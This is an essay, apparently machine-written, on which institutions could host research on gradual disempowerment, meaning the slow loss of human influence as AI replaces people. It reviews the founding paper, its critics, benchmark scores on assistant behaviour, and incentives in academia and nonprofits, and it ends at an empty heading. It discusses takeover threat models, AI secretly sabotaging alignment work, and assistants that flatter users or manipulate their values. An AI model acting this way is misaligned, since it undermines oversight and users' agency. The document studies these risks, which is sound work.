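# Institutional homes for research on gradual disempowerment: universities, nonprofits, AI labs and governments

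## What is gradual disempowerment, and what does research on it need?

Gradual disempowerment is the incremental loss of human influence over large social systems, such as the economy, the state and culture, as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human work and judgment in them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They contrasted it with an abrupt takeover by an AI system, the scenario that had dominated discussion of AI's largest dangers. In their account, companies, governments and audiences each choose AI over people because it does a job better or more cheaply, and together these choices leave people with little say over what happens to them, even if nobody seizes power.

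Research on gradual disempowerment draws on computer science, economics, political science and history, and few research groups combine them. It could be done at universities, nonprofits and think tanks, government bodies, or AI labs (the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind). Which of these suits the work depends on what the argument for gradual disempowerment claims and how those claims could be checked.

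### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures mostly produce things people want, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and also unintentionally, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A factory needs workers who turn up, an army needs soldiers who obey, and a song or a creed needs people who pass it on. Anyone who plans to treat those people badly has to consider that they may refuse to cooperate. This influence is easy to miss because it has existed in every society so far.

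AI could take away firms' and governments' need for people. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* gives the example of a firm that makes hammers. The owner likes the staff and wants to keep them, but a competitor installs robots and AI managers that work all night for less. Customers buy the cheapest hammer, so the owner must automate too or close. Once this has happened in most occupations, withholding labour no longer gives people leverage. They also have less influence as consumers, because most people's spending comes from wages. Votes keep their legal force, but a government that can run its offices, police and army without its citizens has less to fear from ignoring them.

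A state funded by taxes on wages has a financial reason to keep its people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. If AI systems did most of the work and the state relied instead on payments from the few companies that own them, its income would no longer depend on how voters fare, even if elections continued. Those companies could also ask for a lot in return.

Speaking to CBS News, Kulveit compared such a state to today's oil states, which he said tend towards authoritarian rule because they do not rely on most of their citizens for revenue. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, citing Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and adds that most of these countries' citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, a high-income country whose government spends heavily on its citizens. The Saudi case shows that a state can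 treat people generously and still give them almost no say. Norway, by contrast, exports oil and has remained a democracy. It was a democracy before it found the oil, which lends some support to the paper's proposal that legislatures should tax AI early, while they still have a reason to care about the people who would benefit.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that where a social system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. For example, a media company that earns more from outrage than from accuracy will use better tools to produce more outrage. The researchers add that social systems depend on one another. Economic power shapes what people read and what governments decide, and cultural shifts change how people vote and spend. Societies normally use one system to correct failures in another, as when governments regulate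 markets or journalists and voters restrain governments, but they can't do this if people are losing influence in all of the systems at once. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss could become effectively irreversible, and they count permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe even if no AI system ever intended it.

This argument has no measurements behind it yet, and people have disputed several of its steps. *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, a list Douglas posted on 29 May 2025, includes the main objections. One is that people can keep their influence without working if they own a share of the AI economy, much as a saver owns an index fund, and their wealth grows with it. Another is that total wealth will grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. Both objections assume that property rights will survive when the owners contribute nothing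 that the economy or the army needs. Douglas expects that by default they will not, and criticizes many existing models for assuming that they will. The objection about total wealth also doesn't address part of the worry, since people can live comfortably and still have no power.

A harder objection to answer is that well-behaved AI could itself help people notice and reverse the loss. Whether it would depends largely on whose instructions it follows, since a system that faithfully serves a ministry or a company may do nothing for the citizens outside it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes an earlier premise, that progress in AI will continue without interruption. Kulveit and colleagues do rely on that premise, though the nearly two years since their paper appeared have given little reason to expect a halt.

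### The work, and what each kind needs

Douglas wrote his list of projects for other people to take on. He thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours, and he promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans he received. A later edit to the post puts the count at seven, which is some indication of how small the field was.

Much of the list is conceptual. Douglas wants research on how gradual disempowerment interacts with other dangers, since a remedy for one can worsen another. His example is a single nationalised AI lab, which would probably reduce racing between companies and so lower the risk of AI that pursues the wrong goals, but might make a coup easier. He also asks for the strongest versions of the objections, and for descriptions of futures that are both good and feasible. The discussion under the post shows why this work is needed.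 One commenter, who had thought about AI risk at length, said they could not form a coherent picture of gradual disempowerment that matched the paper's claims. Conceptual work costs little and needs no private data, but it takes long stretches of time and an employer who will tolerate any answer. Douglas thinks researchers should at least consider that the best future is one in which nobody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, and some employers would find that conclusion awkward.

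The historical projects are about how power has moved between groups. Douglas suggests studying the Meiji Restoration in Japan, the East India Company's rule in India, and the decline of the British aristocracy, which lost its position with little bloodshed. He also suggests studying technologies, from the printing press to recommendation algorithms. A well-read amateur could write an essay on any of these, but an account that historians would trust takes years of work, including archival research and learning the relevant languages. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the 2025 paper with Douglas, called himself an amateur in these subjects in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He said he hoped historians, sociologists and economists would feel provoked into doing better. He complained that most economists' models cover AI that assists workers but not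 AI that replaces them.

Formal models would test the argument's steps one at a time. A modeller might treat property rights as something that can erode, and ask under what conditions they hold. Douglas also hopes game theory can be extended to groups nested inside groups, so that a model could show a state shaping its citizens' wishes while the citizens shape the state. The most encouraging example so far comes from a workshop on life after AGI that Duvenaud helped to organise, where one speaker argued that military competition limits what states can spend on their citizens' welfare. Another participant answered with a game-theoretic model in which two rival powers reach a stable equilibrium and keep spending heavily on welfare. The disagreement now has a definite form and depends partly on how many powers compete. Work like this needs few resources beyond trained people, but economists,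 political scientists and computer scientists have to meet often enough to challenge one another's arguments.

Indicators are measurable features of the world that would show human influence rising or falling. They are the part of the list that Douglas most wished he had time to work on himself. The work includes choosing indicators, finding ways to measure them, forecasting them and combining them into a balanced set that allows for important things nobody can measure. Deger Turan, chief executive of the forecasting platform Metaculus and a co-author of the 2025 paper, is working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index.

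The obvious measures of disempowerment may not be good ones. Duvenaud doubts that the share of people in work is the right measure, and notes that anyone measuring a group's influence has to decide what it means for the group to want something and work out what would have happened if it had wanted something else. A measure also tends to stop being informative once people are rewarded for improving it.

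Indicators require more from an institution than any of the other projects. The institution needs data, especially usage data, which records what people ask AI systems to do and how the systems respond. It must commit for many years, because a single reading can't show a trend. It needs standing with decision-makers, or nobody will act on a bad reading. It also needs independence from those decision-makers, since Douglas expects that governments may come to have reasons to reduce human influence.

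Simulations need engineers and computing power. Researchers can now run hundreds of AI agents together and watch how ideas spread among them, or whether the group can escape an arrangement that suits none of its members. Duvenaud is enthusiastic about these miniature economies but also calls them ridiculously oversimplified. That criticism seems fair, because researchers may learn about language models from them but little about people.

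A related project of David Duvenaud's has a better built-in test. He and a few collaborators, including Alec Radford, who helped create OpenAI's GPT models, are training a language model only on text written up to 1930. They would then check how much probability it gives to real headlines from 1940. A forecasting method that does well on the past could then be used with a current model to forecast the 2030s. Information about later events can leak into the test in two ways. Later text gets into the training data under the wrong date, and a specific question can hint at its own answer, because people mostly ask about wars that happened. Scoring free text such as headlines reduces the second problem but makes the score sensitive to style, such as a president's new nickname. When Duvenaud described the project, only a few people were working on it, with small models, and he was asking for someone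 with the time to build an organisation to take it over.

The last kind of work is building tools that complement people. Douglas proposes benchmarks that score a person and an AI working together, interfaces that let people contribute more, and studies of what AI does to its users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) calls one such effect situational disempowerment, an individual's loss of accurate beliefs, authentic value judgments or value-aligned action. Tests with real users are expensive, and it is harder to train a model to ask a good question than to leave the user satisfied. A commenter on the list doubted that this work matters much, since full automation would arrive soon afterwards anyway and better tools would probably come from the same general advances that replace people. Douglas answered, while conceding that he might be wrong, that the period in which a person with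 an AI outperforms the AI alone is unusually valuable, so even a modest extension is worth having. This work requires access to strong models and many users. AI labs have plenty of both, while most other institutions have to ask for access.

### Employer, funder, data holder and publisher

An institutional home, strictly speaking, is the organisation that employs the researchers. Three other roles shape their work, and other organisations can fill them. A funder pays for the research, a data holder controls the records it depends on, and a publisher decides whether and in what form to publish it.

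The affiliations listed on the 2025 paper are scattered across many institutions. Kulveit was at the Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS) research group at Charles University in Prague, and Douglas was at Telic Research. Nora Ammann had posts at ACS and at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Turan was at both Metaculus and the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit. David Krueger was at the University of Montreal and Mila, an AI research institute in the same city, and Duvenaud was at the University of Toronto. The paper lists no AI lab, but Duvenaud also spent an extended sabbatical on Anthropic's Alignment Science team, according to his introduction on the podcast of Forethought, a research nonprofit. Affiliations also change quickly, and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, now lists Douglas as a senior researcher at ACS.

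The January paper's acknowledgements name no funder. Later funding for some of the same organisations is easier to trace, though it doesn't show who paid for the paper. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists recommendations of $750,000 for Metaculus and $706,000 for ACS, of which $306,000 was a pledge to match other donations. The funder for ACS was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the receiving charity was Epistea, a Czech association. So a group with a university's name on its papers can receive money from a private donor through a third organisation.

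Nobody served as data holder, because the paper is an argument and used no private records. The authors first posted it themselves, and a machine learning conference published a shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in its proceedings. Douglas posted his list on internet forums, which required no one's approval.

Employers, funders and data holders each have a different kind of power over researchers. An employer can reassign a researcher, and a funder can decline to renew a grant. A data holder can refuse access, or grant it in exchange for review rights, which let the data holder check, delay or alter what an outside researcher publishes. A university economist who studies an AI lab's records under such a contract may be unable to publish an unwelcome result, even though the university is independent of the lab.

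### Criteria for comparing homes

Five criteria follow from these needs.

- **Publishing incentives** concern what an institution rewards. A historian who spends three years on the British aristocracy for an audience of AI researchers needs an employer who counts that as success. It also matters whether the employer can hold a finding back.
- **Funding** covers the amount, how long it lasts, and how many separate sources it comes from. A group with one donor is in a different position from a group with five, even on the same budget.
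- **Access to usage data** ranges from full records, through summaries that the data holder prepares, to whatever a lab chooses to publish.
- **Conflicts of interest** arise when the institution gains or loses by the answer. AI labs sell the systems that replace people, but governments and nonprofits have stakes of their own.
- **Analytic capacity** means enough people with the right skills, and the computing power to support them. Standing with decision-makers is worth little without it, since an official body that cannot analyse the evidence will merely give weight to someone else's conclusions.

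The importance of each of the five criteria depends on the project. For example, a philosopher can do without usage data, but an index of human influence would be badly incomplete without it. We can check the criteria against what each kind of institution has produced since January 2025, because if one looks ideal but has produced nothing, it probably has a defect that the criteria don't cover.

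## How well do universities support this research?

Universities employ most of the historians, political scientists, philosophers and economists whom Douglas lists as needed. They also offer tenure, which lets professors publish unwelcome arguments without losing their jobs. Few of these people have taken up gradual disempowerment. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) names four organisations that work on the risk or at least mention it, and only Kulveit's group at Charles University is attached to a university. The list is one reader's and may be incomplete, but academic careers do give people several reasons to avoid the topic.

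### What academic careers reward

Universities hire through departments. Someone who had spent five years on gradual disempowerment would have to persuade an economics department that the work was economics, or a politics department that it was politics, while competing with people whose papers all clearly fit the department. The best evidence on how combining fields affects a researcher's career comes from other subjects. In *Prominent but Less Productive*, Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2017) studied about 900 scientists at American research centres and found that those who combined fields published fewer papers but received more citations. Because citations take time to accumulate, a hiring committee would see the lower output long before it saw the citations.

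Journals also add a delay. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) found in *Bias against Novelty in Science* that papers combining earlier work in new ways, across the sciences, appeared in less prestigious journals than expected and attracted few citations in their first years. Yet these papers were more likely than others to end up among the most cited. Such slow recognition puts researchers on three-year contracts at a disadvantage.

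Economists also prefer what they call identified results, which use an experiment, or an accident of policy that resembles one, to isolate a cause from everything else that changed. George Akerlof argued in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020) that his profession rewards precision so heavily that it neglects important questions that can only be studied with looser methods. He did not measure this effect, but gradual disempowerment fits his description. Ambitious young economists will probably study questions such as how a chatbot affects the output of call-centre workers, because they can isolate that effect. Nobody can run an experiment on whether property rights survive once their owners contribute nothing.

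Grant panels also seem to disfavour interdisciplinary and novel work. *Interdisciplinary Research Has Consistently Lower Funding Success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) analysed more than 18,000 proposals to an Australian government programme and found that the more distant the fields a proposal combined, the less likely it was to be funded. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that randomly assigned medical research proposals to reviewers, who gave the most novel ones lower scores. These findings may not carry over to research on this subject, because medicine is very different from political philosophy and panels differ between countries. At least one funder, a Czech education ministry programme, has supported such work: *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of gradual disempowerment by the philosopher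 Petr Jedlička.

### The conference route

Peer review can be faster in machine learning. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's largest, has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view or a research direction and need not report new experiments. Kulveit and colleagues released their long paper in the last days of January 2025, as submissions to that year's conference closed. ICML announced its decisions on 1 May and met in Vancouver in July. *Position*, an eleven-page version by the same six authors, was therefore accepted about three months after submission and appeared at the conference less than three months later.

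By comparison, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, now at Carnegie Mellon University, posted a paper on a closely related idea in January 2024. The journal *Philosophical Studies* published it more than a year later, in 2025.

Acceptance at ICML is a limited check on the argument. Most of the conference's reviewers are machine learning researchers, who can judge whether a case is clear and deserves their field's attention but are poorly placed to judge a claim about why states with oil revenue ignore their citizens. The track is a good outlet for computer scientists interested in society, since an ICML paper counts for a great deal in their careers. It is much less useful to social scientists interested in AI, because such a paper counts for very little in a history department, for example.

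Most machine learning papers appear first on arXiv, a free server where authors post work before peer review. An academic quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* observed that in computer science and AI, a complete paper on arXiv can itself confer status. At the end of October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped considering position papers and review articles unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed and accepted them. 404 Media reported that arXiv described the change as firmer enforcement of old rules and blamed AI tools for a flood of papers, including hundreds of review articles a month. arXiv added that other sections might do the same.

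If this rule had been in force in January 2025, and moderators had classed the gradual disempowerment paper as a position paper, arXiv would not have accepted it until May. The three-month wait would hardly have mattered to authors who could also post the paper on their own website. The rule is harder on someone without a suitable conference, such as a sociologist who would normally publish in a slow journal. It also delays arguments about the state but not benchmarks of chatbots, which can be posted at once because they contain new results.

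University researchers can instead post these papers in their institution's repository. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, immediately gives Stanford authors a DOI, the permanent identifier that lets others cite a paper. Independent researchers can only post on a personal website or an internet forum, which count for little on a CV.

arXiv's limit of two papers a month per submitter, introduced in every section on 1 October 2026, is a smaller problem. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, presents it as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation, after submissions almost doubled in two years to 40,363 in September. According to The Insider, a co-authored paper counts only against the person who uploads it, and the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns. Two papers a month is far more than anyone writing carefully about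 the history of political power is likely to need. The limit could even help if it gives moderators time to read borderline papers properly. However, rejected papers count towards the limit, so a position paper submitted without proof of peer review can use up half a month's allowance.

### What academics have argued

Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes, which are abrupt, from accumulative ones. In her accumulative scenario, AI causes many harms that societies could survive one at a time, including manipulation, security failures, mass surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations. Together these harms weaken institutions until a chain of events that a healthier society would have withstood causes a collapse. Gradual disempowerment is a related idea but need not end in collapse, since the societies that Kulveit and colleagues describe may run very efficiently and have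 no need of people.

Joshua Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), in the journal *AI & Society*, argues that people who hand their decisions to AI will lose the skills of critical thinking, decision-making and caring for one another, and that past some tipping point they will lose control of society. Much of the evidence for the first half of this claim comes from university research on older machines, which Collins has gathered. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automating routine work leaves human operators with only the rare, difficult cases and takes away the practice that would prepare them. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people with an imperfect decision aid did worse than people with none. Collins thinks there is little good research yet on deskilling by recent AI. Evidence that individuals lose skills also falls well short of showing that society will become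 powerless, since an operator can retrain but a population that has lost its leverage may have no way to get it back.

A mostly academic team led from the University of Toronto has tried to make the political part of the argument more specific. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, treats government as a loop in which citizens send demands, institutions process them, and the results return in a form that citizens can contest. It describes seven ways AI could break the loop, one of which concerns public consultations. Officials have long taken a fluent, well-argued letter as a sign that its writer knows and cares about the issue. Once everyone writes with AI, such letters no longer show this, even if every letter comes from a real citizen and every model works as intended.

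The team argues that three of the seven problems would persist however well developers aligned their models, because they arise from easily generated text, the volume of submissions and the replacement of human labour. Three others come partly from alignment methods, such as when models tuned in similar ways narrow the range of opinions people express. None of the seven requires AI to replace people completely, so researchers could look for them now. For example, a government agency could test whether its staff still draw correct conclusions from public comments.

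The draft has 28 authors, whose affiliations include Berkeley, ETH Zürich, Michigan, Cambridge, Oxford and several nonprofits. Most of the senior authors are computer scientists, but the central model comes from 1960s political science. One would expect this from the incentives, since political scientists have had little reason to write about AI, so computer scientists are reading political theory instead.

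### The sociological objection

The most developed academic criticism so far is Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026. Jedlička works at the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, a public research body separate from the universities. His two main examples are Kasirzadeh's paper and the one by Kulveit and colleagues. He mainly objects that every feedback loop in them makes matters worse, with people losing influence in one area, then in another as a result, and nobody organising to stop it.

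Jedlička thinks history makes this implausible. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that the workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. He also argues that people respond to what they expect as well as what has happened, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail. AI could therefore provoke an upheaval before it can replace most people, and the upheaval could redirect or halt its development. He calls this a social singularity. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have different institutions, whereas Kulveit and colleagues write of a global and permanent outcome.

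The machine-breakers fit his argument poorly. He concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived, and the British government put them down with soldiers who followed orders. Workers won far more in later decades, when a strike could close a factory. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that this supports their case, because resistance succeeds when those in power need the resisters, and AI would remove that need. They also consider a revolt, and expect security forces equipped with AI to contain it.

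Their reply is strong for the late stages of the process but weak for the early ones, when armies still need soldiers, firms still need staff, and a backlash could work as well as earlier ones did. The disagreement is mostly about timing, and Jedlička gives no estimate of when a backlash would come. He accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for years before any unrest, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. On divergence between countries, Kulveit and colleagues could answer that a state that protects human jobs and human officials may, like the hammer maker who keeps his staff, fall behind a rival that does not. It is unsettled whether rivalry has that effect, and there were competing arguments about it at Duvenaud's workshop.

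Historians of labour movements could do much to narrow this disagreement, for example by comparing how indispensable workers were in the labour disputes they won and in those they lost. Universities have many such historians, but the critique came from a philosopher, about nineteen months after the paper it answers.

### Economists on AI that replaces people

Duvenaud's complaint that economists model AI as assisting workers and ignore the possibility that it replaces them is less true than it used to be. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford warned that efforts to build human-like AI push companies to replace workers instead of assisting them, which reduces workers' bargaining power. Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already argued in 2021, according to a summary by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, that AI that displaces workers also weakens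 a society's political capacity to correct its course.

Pascual Restrepo of Yale goes furthest in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). His model assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. He separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is useful but not essential. As computing power grows, computers take over all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some supplementary work. Wages end up equal to the cost of the computing power that could do the same job, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Wages need not fall in absolute terms, because total output becomes enormous.

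In Restrepo's model, as the title implies, people could stop working with little effect on the economy. Kulveit and colleagues say that at this point withholding labour no longer gives people leverage. Restrepo derives the result from explicit assumptions that others can alter. The model doesn't include a government that might stop listening to its citizens or owners who might lose their property, so it supports the economic half of the argument but leaves the political half in the state Douglas described. In a sign of wider interest, a research agenda by Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal (2025) lists the distribution of decision-making power as one of nine main questions about very advanced AI.

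Restrepo's paper also shows that the preference for identified results has limits. Economists publish theory about events that have not happened, as long as it is mathematical. An essay on the same subject without equations would probably be harder to publish.

### Measuring what chatbots do to their users

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether AI assistants support human agency, comes mostly from outside universities. It defines agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through action. Three of the four authors list only independent organisations, such as Apart Research and AI Safety Cape Town. The fourth, Jacy Reese Anthis, lists the University of Chicago and Stanford alongside the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit.

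The team chose six behaviours and used a language model, GPT-4.1, to write 3,000 candidate messages from imaginary users for each. The same model rated the messages, and a procedure that selects dissimilar ones reduced them to 500 per behaviour. Each of 25 assistants then answered all 3,000 remaining messages. Another model, OpenAI's o3, marked each answer out of ten, deducting points for listed faults. For example, if a student asks for help understanding a statistics problem without being given the solution, an assistant that gives the solution anyway loses seven points. The average scores across all the assistants were low.

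| Behaviour | What happens in each test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | The user holds an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with a conventional benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | A dense paragraph contains one false statement | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | The user asks the assistant to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
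| Encourage learning | The user wants guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | The user proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | The request lacks crucial information | 24.2% |

Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest at respecting unusual values, at 25.1%. The newest models asked far more clarifying questions than older ones, and four of them scored between 62% and 81%. This improvement did not extend to other behaviours. Several versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90% at maintaining social boundaries, but the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%.

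People agree only loosely about what supports agency, which limits how much these scores can show. The team asked 468 paid volunteers to judge 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3 agreed with the average human judgment at 0.58, while individual people agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32. This is reassuring about o3 as a grader, but it gives less support to the idea that each answer has one right grade. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating the scores as a target. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier and have since been superseded.

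A deeper problem is that each of the benchmark's tests is a single message from one imaginary person, while gradual disempowerment concerns the influence of whole populations. Assistants could score 100% on all six behaviours in an economy that had stopped employing anyone. The benchmark is more useful for studying situational disempowerment in individuals, but even there it measures how the assistant behaves and not what happens to the user afterwards.

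### Freedom, time and data

Anyone with a modest budget can detect a change like the fall in Claude's score at maintaining social boundaries. Explaining it requires knowing how Anthropic trained the two generations of models, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that they lack that information for most leading systems. They also had to test the models with invented users. University researchers have gained access to real conversations mainly by working with a company, as Duvenaud did when he co-wrote *Who's in Charge?* with researchers at Anthropic.

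In return, universities offer independence that is hard to get elsewhere. Jedlička could criticize the field's best-known paper for its superficial use of sociology without approval from an AI lab or from a donor who wanted the field to grow. A tenured professor can also recommend that nobody build AGI. Restrepo's lack of usage data did not hold him back, because his model needed none.

However, tenure does not protect the doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who do much of the work on short contracts. Disciplinary hiring and slow journals also affect them most. AI labs can pay them several times as much, and some established academics have left for labs too. Tenured professors can ignore most of these pressures, but they usually spent a decade working on other topics to get tenure.

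Universities' slow pace matters more for some projects than for others. A study of how the British aristocracy lost power can reasonably take three years, and its findings will still be useful then, but a benchmark of chatbots is out of date within a year. An index of human influence would have to continue for decades, while research grants commonly last three to five years and rarely reward repeating the same measurement.

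## What have nonprofits and think tanks produced, and how far do funders steer them?

Nonprofits avoid most of the obstacles that keep academics from studying gradual disempowerment. They have no departments to satisfy, can put a historian and a programmer on the same project, and can publish within a week. But they depend on donors, few of whom have funded this subject so far.

### Who does the work

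ACS, which led the 2025 paper, is partly a university group, based at Charles University's Center for Theoretical Study, and partly a group funded separately by donors. The Czech state's register of research results links *Position*, the conference version of the paper, to the general support that Czech research institutions receive for their long-term development. This entry confirms the tie to the university but doesn't show how much the state contributed to the paper.

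ACS hires more like a nonprofit than a university. In October 2025, *ACS is hiring* (Kulveit, 2025) advertised one- to two-year contracts in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area, at $80,000 to $300,000. One post was for a Gradual Disempowerment Research Fellow, who could choose between economic modelling, theory about groups of interacting agents, historical analysis and other approaches. Kulveit promised staff freedom to express their views in public. He also noted that ACS publishes papers academics will recognise, so staff can fall back on an ordinary academic career. For a young researcher worried about hiring committees, that is an advantage over a nonprofit that publishes only on its own website. ACS was also one of the institutions behind *Who's in Charge?*, the study with Anthropic.

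The AI Objectives Institute, which is connected to the 2025 paper through Turan, has done much less on the subject. Its main product has been Talk to the City, software that uses language models to summarise large numbers of public comments. The software fits one remedy Kulveit and colleagues proposed, making democratic processes faster and more representative, but it is a consultation tool, not a study of whether people are losing influence.

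Forethought has more staff and a broader agenda. Max Dalton, William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded it in its present form in 2024, modelling it partly on Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed. Its staff trained in computer science, history, economics, physics, philosophy and mathematics, which is close to the mix that research on gradual disempowerment needs. Forethought published more than 20 research papers in its first year, according to its *Donate* page. The best-known papers are about AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize power, and the chance that AI will speed up its own development.

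Forethought's work on gradual disempowerment consists mainly of a podcast episode with Douglas, *Is Gradual Disempowerment Inevitable?*, and a set of critical notes by Davidson. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) does not list the subject among its research topics. It names AI character, coups, deals with AI systems and the governance of space among the likely work for 2026. When Forethought launched, a reader asked whether plans to avoid gradual disempowerment would be in scope. A team member said yes, but that colleagues disagreed about how valuable the work was. The team member also had doubts, thinking that people would probably see the bad scenarios coming and act, that some of the likelier outcomes seemed more strange than bad, and that the rest would be hard to prevent.

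RAND, an American nonprofit founded in 1948, is the largest and most established of these organisations. It does policy research for government and private clients and has its research reports peer-reviewed. It came to the subject in 2026, later than ACS or Forethought. In March, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argued in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that to benefit from AI, humanity needs arrangements for living alongside it in which people keep meaningful agency, and enough stability between rival powers to build those arrangements. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the five authors, published a mathematical model of lost agency the following month.

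### Davidson's doubts

Davidson spent a couple of days on the 2025 paper and posted his notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), without revising them. They are still among the most useful criticisms of the paper. No university would count them as a publication, and a journal would have taken a year or more to publish them.

Davidson mainly argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment are really examples of two other risks. Some depend on misalignment, meaning AI systems that don't pursue what their developers or users want. Others concentrate power among humans, because most people lose influence but a few owners, executives and officials keep theirs. He accepts that there are coherent scenarios in which alignment succeeds and everyone still loses power, but guesses that they are ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe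 caused by misaligned AI.

He goes through the economy, culture and the state in turn. On the economy, he expands on the objection that people can live off capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition between AI workers may push their pay down to what it costs to run them, because more computing power can be built quickly, and governments could tax the rest. Owners need no special skill to keep up, because AI can invest for them. On culture, he argues that people with money will still decide what sells, even if AI produces nearly everything people watch and read. Those who consume things that ruin them will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are flourishing.

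Davidson finds the argument about the state persuasive for ordinary citizens, but he can't see how presidents and the heads of AI labs would let themselves be sidelined. He argues that a handful of governments and companies would control the most powerful AI systems. Their leaders could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and would be few enough to strike a deal with one another.

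Kulveit answered that holding an office or title is different from having power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, as its predecessors have since about the thirteenth century, but the king now has almost no say in how the money is spent. The people at the top of large institutions often serve the institution more than they direct it. Kulveit expects AI systems inside a ministry to be aligned with the ministry, in which case its human head might end up signing whatever the systems produce. Another reader objected to the example because English kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II was driven out. The objection is a good one for the seventeenth century. Later monarchs gave up most of their remaining power without a fight, though what had happened to their predecessors may have influenced them.

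Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about where people's wants come from. Davidson treats wants as something people bring to the market, while Kulveit thinks culture largely creates them, so whoever produces most of the culture will shape what consumers ask for. He observed that anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money can already change what a billionaire believes. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems that make the culture. But human ownership does little to answer Kulveit's point, because a company that owns such systems will usually direct them towards whatever holds people's attention.

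Part of the dispute is about labels. If a few hundred people keep their power and eight billion lose theirs, most readers of the 2025 paper would say its warning had come true. Davidson partly agrees, and credits the paper with describing a new route to concentrated power, in which elites let markets and competition take their course without anyone needing to plot. The distinction between coups and slow drift still matters for research. Researchers worried about coups will look for hidden loyalties in AI systems and weak points in military command, while those worried about slow drift will want indicators of influence, and data on them from before the drift began.

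Davidson also doubts that the most distinctive version of the scenario would last. It requires moderately misaligned AI, which behaves well enough not to seize power but not well enough to protect people's interests. By then, however, companies would have millions of very fast AI systems working on alignment. If those systems were mostly trustworthy, they would improve alignment, and each improvement would make the next easier. If they were secretly sabotaging the work, the danger would be the familiar one of an AI takeover. He allows for a middle case in which the systems pursue their rewards without helping with the problem or hiding it.

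He then builds the strongest scenario he can for the other side. In it, about 20 companies develop frontier AI and hundreds more adapt it for particular markets. Firms gain by deploying slightly misaligned systems, and people adopt beliefs that excuse this, such as that an AI is entitled to spend resources on something pointless if it wants to. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. Careful investors keep their share for a while, but they are a shrinking minority and end up using the same systems. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected.

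He advised waiting. A coup or a takeover could be over before anyone could respond, but a gradual problem becomes visible as it develops, and by then researchers will understand it better and have stronger AI to help. He added that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a very good outcome, because people are often selfish and incompetent. This is a reasonable case for postponing work on remedies but a weak one for postponing measurement, since an index that starts in 2035 will have no reading for 2026. Waiting also works only if institutions still respond when the evidence arrives, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

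### RAND's model of lost agency

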